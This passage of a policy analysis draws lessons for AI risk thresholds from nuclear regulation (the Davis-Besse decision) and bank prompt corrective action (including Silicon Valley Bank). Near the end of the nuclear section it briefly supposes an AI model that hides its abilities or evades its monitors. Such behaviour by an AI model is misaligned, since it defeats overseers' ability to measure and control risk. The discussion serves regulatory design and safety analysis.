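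ONR also does not apply this framework to nuclear security. It explains that an "intelligent adversary" plans attacks deliberately, so security threats do not lend themselves to numerical estimates as many safety problems do. It relies instead on the government's threat assessment, the attractiveness and vulnerability of targets, and the harm an attack could cause. A mature regulator with good data on equipment failures has therefore declined to put numbers on the risk of deliberate attack, which is the main kind of risk in AI risk models of bioterrorism and cybercrime.

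Judgement can also be too cautious. Many people in the sector told the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), which reviewed British nuclear regulation, that unclear interpretation of "reasonably practicable" encouraged risk aversion and added costs and delay. The taskforce's final report, the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, recommends that the government, not individual regulators, define how much risk is tolerable. The government supported all 47 recommendations in March 2026, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026).

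### Davis-Besse: an estimate above the guideline

In 2001, an operator in South Carolina found serious cracks in several nozzles, the tubes that pass through the lid of a reactor vessel. A broken nozzle could let the cooling water escape. In August, the NRC asked the operators of the most susceptible reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. An inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until it refuelled at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, then compromised and let it run until 16 February.

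In March, FirstEnergy found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through the cracks and eaten through the six-inch steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining remained, which was not designed to hold the pressure and had begun to bulge. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, reconstructs the NRC's estimate. The NRC put the chance of a nozzle failing and causing a major leak at 1 in 50 a year. FirstEnergy supplied the figure of 1 in 370 for the chance that such a leak would damage the core. Multiplying the two gives about 1 in 18,500 a year, or 5.4 × 10<sup>−5</sup>.

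This was more than five times the level above which the NRC would not normally consider a change. For the seven extra weeks alone, the NRC calculated a probability of about 1 in 200,000, ten times the limit suggested in its guidance on relaxing a plant's operating rules. Officials told GAO that the risk was acceptable because it was temporary and that they had allowed much higher risks elsewhere. They also said this was not the estimate they had used, but GAO found no records to support them.

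The estimate was also too low because it covered nozzles breaking off but left out corrosion, although the NRC had known for decades that boric acid could corrode reactor parts. The staff did not analyse the uncertainty either, which GAO's consultants thought would have been large enough to make the estimate of questionable value.

### What part the estimate and cost played

The NRC had no specific guidance on when to shut down a plant, so it used an earlier version of Regulatory Guide 1.174. In September 2001, the staff concluded that Davis-Besse met only one of the guide's five principles, and later doubted even that. GAO found no analysis of how the plant came to meet the other four before the NRC accepted the February 2002 shutdown date.

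Officials gave GAO conflicting accounts of the risk estimate's role. Some had accepted the delay largely because of it. One said he had ignored it, and another had wanted a shutdown because the data were too poor for a good estimate. The consultants concluded that the estimate was important to the decision, but that probably nobody would ever know how important.

The role of cost is also unclear. In December 2002, the NRC's inspector general found that the delay was due in large part to a desire to spare FirstEnergy the expense of an early shutdown. Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, rejected this finding on behalf of the Commission, which he chaired. He pointed out that the expert staff had unanimously agreed that running the plant until February raised no significant safety concern. GAO found no evidence in the NRC's records to support or refute the inspector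 general's conclusion.

Meserve also argued that the staff had been right about the cracks, since those FirstEnergy found were within the range the staff had predicted. This is a fair defence of their analysis of the cracks, but that analysis did not cover corrosion. Regulatory Guide 1.174 now warns that the risk from anything an assessment leaves out is hard or impossible to measure.

The Commission did accept that the staff should have recorded their reasons sooner. The NRC did not send FirstEnergy its written assessment until a year after the decision, which is one reason these disputes are so hard to settle. An advisory threshold gives little protection if officials can allow a plant to exceed it without explaining why at the time.

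### What a fixed rule would have done

If an estimate above 10<sup>−5</sup> had automatically required a shutdown, Davis-Besse would have closed by the end of 2001. That would have been the right result partly by luck, because the estimate left out the most serious danger. A trigger at 10<sup>−4</sup> would have let the plant keep running. An automatic trigger would also have given FirstEnergy a strong reason to argue for lower inputs, and the NRC's own estimate kept changing that autumn.

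A strict inspection deadline, which needs no risk estimate, would have led inspectors to find the hole about seven weeks earlier. But the hole had probably been growing for several years. If it took four years to form, the earlier shutdown would have cut the time the plant spent in danger by only about 3%.

After finding cracks in its own reactors, France adopted a more useful rule, which required operators to remove the insulation and examine the nozzles every time they refuelled. A rule like this could well have revealed the leaks at Davis-Besse years earlier. This supports making regular testing of AI compulsory, even if the results only inform a decision, because a risk estimate cannot trigger mitigations for a danger that nobody has looked for.

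Davis-Besse was already subject to a fixed rule that allowed no leaks through the reactor's pressure boundary. But the NRC believed it needed proof of a leak to order a shutdown under that rule, and it could not get that proof without shutting down the plant to inspect it. Anthropic's draft federal bill could create a similar problem by requiring the government to prove an imminent risk before it can stop a model. The UK and EU approaches partly avoid this by requiring companies to justify their own safety.

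By 2004, the NRC had ordered only one operating plant to shut down in its 28-year history. It did so in 1987, after finding control room staff asleep. This does not prove the NRC was too lenient, because operators may usually agree to shut down before they receive an order. GAO still recommended specific guidance on shutdowns. The NRC refused, saying its existing guidance was sufficient, but it improved its inspectors' training on corrosion and leaks.

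Problems with unexplained judgement have continued. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026) examined the NRC's approval of a request that appeared to let some plants test important valves every six years instead of every two. The request contained no risk information, and the NRC had not questioned this. The office found no departure from the 10<sup>−4</sup> goal and no immediate safety issue, but concluded that the public could not have understood the decision from the NRC's explanation.

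### What AI regulators could borrow

Nuclear regulators have much better evidence than AI regulators. They have decades of records on how often pumps, valves and other components fail, and they oversee a small number of designs that change slowly, so problems at one plant can reveal problems at another. Before the Davis-Besse decision, for example, the NRC knew that the manufacturer's six other reactors all had cracked nozzles and leaks. An AI developer, by contrast, may replace its best model within months, and the new model may have abilities that nobody has tested.

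The NRC can also refuse or revoke a licence, and it keeps inspectors at every operating plant. It had about 2,900 employees in 2004, roughly 20 times as many as the EU's AI Office had recently.

Even with these advantages, nuclear risk estimates can change a lot. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the NRC's use of risk assessments, describes two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Initial calculations estimated that one was about 13 times as likely as the other to have an accident. After recalculation, the ratio fell to two.

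Nuclear practice therefore supports caution about letting an AI risk estimate decide anything alone, but it is weaker evidence for leaving the decision to developers. The NRC exercises its discretion over operators that must already have safeguards and a licence. The state AI laws in California, New York and Illinois require neither, so an advisory threshold would leave an AI developer much freer than a nuclear operator.

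Some nuclear practices would help even while AI risk estimates are poor. A regulator could require several independent safeguards, so that others remain if a classifier fails unnoticed, as Anthropic's did. It could also require developers to list what their estimates leave out, and require any developer that exceeds a threshold to publish the reasons before release.

ONR's reason for excluding security from its numerical framework applies most clearly to terrorists and criminals who misuse AI. Accidents, such as an agent damaging a system by mistake, are closer to equipment failures because regulators can count incidents and near misses. A model that deliberately hides its abilities or evades its monitors would be harder to classify. It might behave more like an intelligent adversary than like faulty equipment, in which case a low incident count could falsely reassure regulators.

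## Bank regulation: capital ratios that trigger action automatically

US bank regulators have much less freedom than US nuclear regulators, who can let a plant keep running when its estimated risk is above a guideline. Since 1991, federal law has required bank regulators to act when a bank's capital falls below set levels. In the worst cases, they must normally close the bank within 90 days. Congress chose this system, called prompt corrective action, because it no longer trusted supervisors to act in time.

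### Why Congress limited supervisors' discretion

A bank's capital is the value of its assets minus what it owes. It absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. If a US bank fails, a federal insurance fund repays depositors, today generally up to $250,000 each. This protects savers but makes it expensive to delay closing a failing bank.

Suppose a savings institution has assets of $95 million and owes its depositors $100 million. If regulators close it at once, the deposit insurance fund loses $5 million. If it stays open, its owners may take a bet that is equally likely to gain or lose $15 million. If they win, they have $10 million and the fund pays nothing. If they lose, the fund pays $20 million. The bet breaks even on average, but it doubles the fund's average loss to $10 million because the owners have no equity left to absorb losses.

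After many savings institutions failed in the 1980s, critics accused regulators of acting too late and too gently. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) examined 72 banks that had trouble meeting minimum capital standards. In about half the cases, supervision neither improved the bank's capital nor fixed the underlying problem. Regulators could choose from many penalties but preferred to work informally with banks. GAO judged that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of the 72 cases. Banks were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest powers, although regulators may have used those powers on banks that were easier to save.

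GAO proposed a "tripwire system" that would tie forceful action to specific unsafe practices. Congress passed a version of it in December 1991, when the bank insurance fund was close to insolvency. The law required regulators to act when a bank's capital fell too low. For other problems, such as bad management or poor-quality loans, it told regulators to set standards but let them decide whether to act on most violations. Regulators made little use of that power, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011).

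### The five capital categories

The rules use several ratios. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets. Risk-based ratios give safer assets less weight, so a government bond counts for less than a business loan. The risk-based ratios differ in what they count as capital. The narrowest measure, common equity tier 1, counts mainly shareholders' money.

The table shows the main capital ratios for national banks as of July 2026, taken from *Capital measures and capital categories* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

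| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 | Common equity tier 1 | Leverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |

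A bank that fails even one test for either of the top two categories falls into a lower one. The fifth category, critically undercapitalised, has a separate test and covers banks whose tangible equity is 2% of total assets or less. Tangible equity excludes assets such as goodwill that would be worth little if the bank failed.

### One bank's way down

Suppose a bank, Cedar, has $1 billion of assets and loses money on property loans for a year. For simplicity, all its capital counts as tangible equity, and its leverage ratio is always its weakest capital measure.

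| Date | Capital | Assets | Leverage ratio | Category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 September | $60 million | $1,000 million | 6.0% | Well capitalised |
| 31 December | $45 million | $985 million | 4.6% | Adequately capitalised |
| 31 March | $35 million | $975 million | 3.6% | Undercapitalised |
| 30 June | $25 million | $965 million | 2.6% | Significantly undercapitalised |
| 30 September | $18 million | $958 million | 1.9% | Critically undercapitalised |

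In December, little changes. Cedar may not pay a dividend that would make it undercapitalised, but that rule applies to every bank.

The compulsory measures begin in March. Under the statute, reproduced in govinfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, Cedar must submit a plan to restore its capital. The plan is normally due within 45 days, by 15 May. Any company that controls Cedar must guarantee the plan, up to 5% of Cedar's assets. The regulator normally has 60 days to respond. Until it accepts the plan, Cedar cannot increase its total assets, and it generally cannot open branches or enter new lines of business. If Cedar fails to submit an acceptable plan, the regulator must treat it as significantly undercapitalised.

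In June, the regulator must take at least one action from a list that includes dismissing directors and shrinking the bank. It must make Cedar sell shares or merge, limit the interest the bank pays on deposits, and restrict its dealings with affiliated companies, unless it determines that these steps would not help. Cedar also needs permission to give senior executives bonuses or raises.

By 29 December, 90 days after Cedar becomes critically undercapitalised, the regulator must normally appoint a receiver to take over the bank and sell it or its assets. The regulator can take a different action only if it documents why that action would work better and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, agrees. This exception lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator determines again that the alternative would work better.

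If Cedar's capital is still critically low on average in the quarter that begins about 270 days after September, the regulator must appoint a receiver. Cedar can avoid this only if the heads of both agencies certify that it is viable and it meets conditions such as positive net worth and sustainable earnings.

Regulators can depart from the categories more easily to be strict than to be lenient. After a hearing, they can treat an unsafe bank as if it were one category lower, but they cannot move it into the critical category this way. To be lenient towards a critically undercapitalised bank, they need a second agency's consent, written reasons and an expiry date. A rule like this would have required the NRC to write down its reasons before it let Davis-Besse keep running, whereas it actually did so a year later.

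### The record in the financial crisis

Regulators rarely needed these rules until 2008. GAO's 2011 review found that 569 banks fell into one of the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010. By the end of that period, 270 of them had failed, and another 46 had dissolved with little or no loss to the insurance fund. A further 223 were still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks, and only 30 had recovered.

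All 270 failures cost the fund money, partly because GAO did not count as failures the 46 banks that closed at little cost to the fund. The losses were large, with a median of 27.7% of a failed bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 banks that failed without first falling into the three lowest categories. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that prompt corrective action reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

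At a loss of 27.7%, Cedar's failure would cost the fund about $265 million, even though its books showed $18 million more in assets than debts when it reached the last category. Closing the bank and selling its assets quickly would explain part of the gap, but much of it would probably be losses that Cedar had not yet recorded. Congress set the closure line above zero to provide a safety margin, which was far too small during the crisis.

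GAO's comparison cannot show what would have happened without the law. Banks that stayed out of trouble because they feared the triggers are not among the failures, and FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to avoid the triggers.

Regulators also credited the rule with helping them close failing banks. State regulators often faced heavy pressure to wait, and the law gave them the power and a procedure to close a critically undercapitalised bank. The 90-day deadline gave buyers time to inspect a bank, which FDIC officials said led to higher bids. These accounts are weaker evidence than an independent comparison because regulators were describing their own work, but they fit the reason Congress passed the law. The agencies' inspectors general also concluded that regulators had implemented the rule appropriately, but that a framework based on capital had inherent limits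 (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011).

### Capital falls late

The main limitation of capital triggers is that they take effect late. A borrower usually misses several payments before the bank records a loss, and only the recorded loss reduces capital. Nearly half of the banks that failed after activating a trigger had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less.

Other measures gave earlier warnings. At the start of 2007, bad loans made up 1.29% of assets at the banks that later failed, twice the share at healthy banks. A year later, before most of the failures, the share was 4.54% at the banks that later failed and 1.25% at healthy banks. GAO also built a statistical model that combined capital with earnings, bad loans, liquidity and unstable funding. For early 2008, the model estimated an average risk of failure over the next year of about 20% for banks that later failed without tripping a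 capital trigger, and 3% for healthy banks.

Supervisors had noticed many of the problems. Of 252 failed banks that GAO reviewed, 82.5% had been on a watch list within two years of failing, with a median of 631 days between listing and failure. Yet in many cases regulators took no enforcement action, or acted only in the last days before the bank failed or hit a capital trigger. Congress had removed much of their discretion over banks with the lowest capital, but they continued to delay action against banks with more.

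GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers, and 23 of the 29 experts and officials it surveyed wanted some change to the rule. But measures that signal trouble earlier produce more false alarms. In GAO's model, a large rise in bad loans (one standard deviation) increased a bank's chance of failing within a year from 2.8% to 7.8%. If regulators closed every bank with a 7.8% risk, about 12 out of 13 would have survived the year anyway. An early signal like this could reasonably trigger an inspection or a pause in growth, but regulators should wait for stronger evidence before closing a bank.

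Regulators have since made the capital tests stricter. A well-capitalised bank now needs a tier 1 ratio of 8%, up from 6% in 2011, and must also pass a new common equity test. Kupiec (2016), in *Fixing prompt corrective action*, suggested a ratio based on nonperforming assets as an early warning. But the automatic categories in the July 2026 rules still depend on capital. The regulator may downgrade a bank for an uncorrected poor rating for loans, management, earnings or liquidity, but it does not have to.

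### The size line and Silicon Valley Bank

Capital categories apply to banks of every size, but in 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress also told the Federal Reserve to impose stricter standards on banking groups with at least $50 billion of assets. These standards included stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a hypothetical recession, and requirements to hold enough cash and easily sold assets. Like a compute threshold for AI models, the asset threshold selected firms for closer examination but did not show that any of them was unsafe.

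In 2018, Congress raised the asset threshold for stricter standards to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply them to banks with at least $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors. Its parent group tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and had about $212 billion of assets when the bank failed in March 2023.

SVB had invested much of its customers' money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March 2023, the group announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March. Regulators closed the bank that day.

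The capital triggers were never activated. The table compares the group's capital and liquidity at the end of 2022, using figures from the Federal Reserve's 2023 review. The liquidity ratio measures whether a bank has enough easily sold assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals under stress.

| Measure | Result | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common equity tier 1, as reported | 12.1% | 6.5% to be well capitalised |
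| Same, counting losses on bonds available for sale | 10.4% | 6.5% to be well capitalised |
| Liquidity ratio, reduced version | 103.1% | 100% |
| Liquidity ratio, full version | 90.8% | 100% |

*Banks' Unrealized Losses, Part 2* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) explains that SVB had lawfully chosen not to count unrealised losses on bonds available for sale. Counting them would have reduced the group's core capital by $1.9 billion, but the group would have had to lose about $8.6 billion to fall below the 4.5% line for undercapitalised banks. Neither figure includes unrealised losses on bonds that SVB planned to hold to maturity. The Congressional Research Service also found that SVB did not stand out from similar banks on this measure, so a trigger strict enough to catch SVB would probably have caught several others.

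The liquidity ratio would have given more warning. The Federal Reserve calculated that SVB was below 100% on the full version at the end of every month from March 2022 to February 2023. SVB would have passed the reduced version every time. Neither version applied to SVB at that point, but the old rules would have imposed the full one because the group was large and had more than $10 billion of foreign exposure.

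Meeting the full requirement would not have been enough for SVB to survive the run. In February it was about $14 billion short of the liquid assets it needed to pass, and customers withdrew almost three times that amount in one day. But a trigger one year earlier could have forced the bank to change its balance sheet while it still had time. The Federal Reserve also notes that SVB might have managed its money differently if the rule had applied.

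Transition periods added to the delay. The group would have had its first supervisory stress test in 2020 under the rules before 2018, but the new rules postponed it to 2024, a year after the bank failed. A long transition suits a bank that grows slowly, but SVB reached a size that called for stricter supervision well before the stricter tests took effect.

### A measure the bank could change

SVB had its own limits on interest-rate risk, and it had exceeded the long-term limits on and off since 2017. In April 2022, it dealt with a breach by changing its model's assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits. This lowered the estimated risk without changing the bonds or deposits. According to the Federal Reserve, SVB also switched to less cautious assumptions in its liquidity stress tests and removed hedges that would have protected it from rising rates.

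This is a real example of the problem that Koessler and colleagues feared with AI risk thresholds.

SVB's supervisors had enough evidence to act without a trigger. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar firms. Supervisors had spent more than seven months drafting an informal enforcement agreement and had not delivered it when the bank closed. SVB also broke a federal rule by holding too few liquid assets for its own stress test. No law made a response to that violation automatic, but the Federal Reserve concluded that supervisors should have demanded immediate action.

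### The dispute over who was to blame

The Federal Reserve's 2023 review partly attributed SVB's failure to weaker standards after 2018 and less assertive supervision. The Fed's inspector general placed more blame on the supervisory staff. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the inspector general attributed less intensive supervision to the relaxed rules only for the period when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion of assets.

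A new review that the Federal Reserve commissioned from the consulting firm Starling goes further. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, announced its first findings in September 2026. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports her summary that staff knew or should have known about SVB's weaknesses by March 2022, and that the relaxed rules did not cause the delay. Examiners had believed it was safer for them personally to do nothing than to risk a mistake.

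Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the report an attempt to rewrite history and prepare for more deregulation. The Federal Reserve has not published the full report. Campbell (2026) reports in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* that the preliminary findings mostly assess three earlier government reviews. They therefore add little independent evidence so far.

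The two explanations are compatible, because relaxing the rules that would have forced examiners to act does more damage if examiners feel safer doing nothing. Examination teams must now report every month to senior supervisors on any matter where they were unsure whether to act. Senior supervisors therefore learn where examiners hesitated, but they can hesitate too.

### What a capital ratio can and cannot show about AI

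A capital ratio is an accounting measure of a bank's cushion against losses. Calculating it does not require an estimate of the probability that the bank will fail. It does require some judgement, such as how much a loan is worth, but much less than predicting how many terrorist groups will attempt an attack. Prompt corrective action is therefore good evidence that legislators can make action automatic, but not a precedent for using a risk estimate as the trigger.

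Capital is also a safeguard in itself, so a bank that raises more of it to stay above a trigger becomes safer. An AI developer, by contrast, can get below a risk threshold without making its model any safer. AI regulators could imitate the banking rule more closely by tying a trigger to the measured strength of a safeguard, such as the share of dangerous requests that a classifier blocks when independent testers attack it. Developers could still train their classifiers to pass the test, so the testers would have to keep changing their attacks.

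Timing matters at least as much for AI as for banks. Prompt corrective action gives a bank 45 days to write a plan, but SVB collapsed in two days. Since nobody can recall downloaded weights, the most important AI triggers have to work before release. Capability tests can be used then, whereas incident counts are harder to manipulate but only available after something has gone wrong.

Banking law also requires a review when a bank's failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million. The inspector general of the bank's regulator must investigate why the bank failed and how the regulator supervised it. The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General published its *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) under this requirement, six months after the collapse. An AI law could require a similar review after a serious incident, even if its risk thresholds were only advisory.
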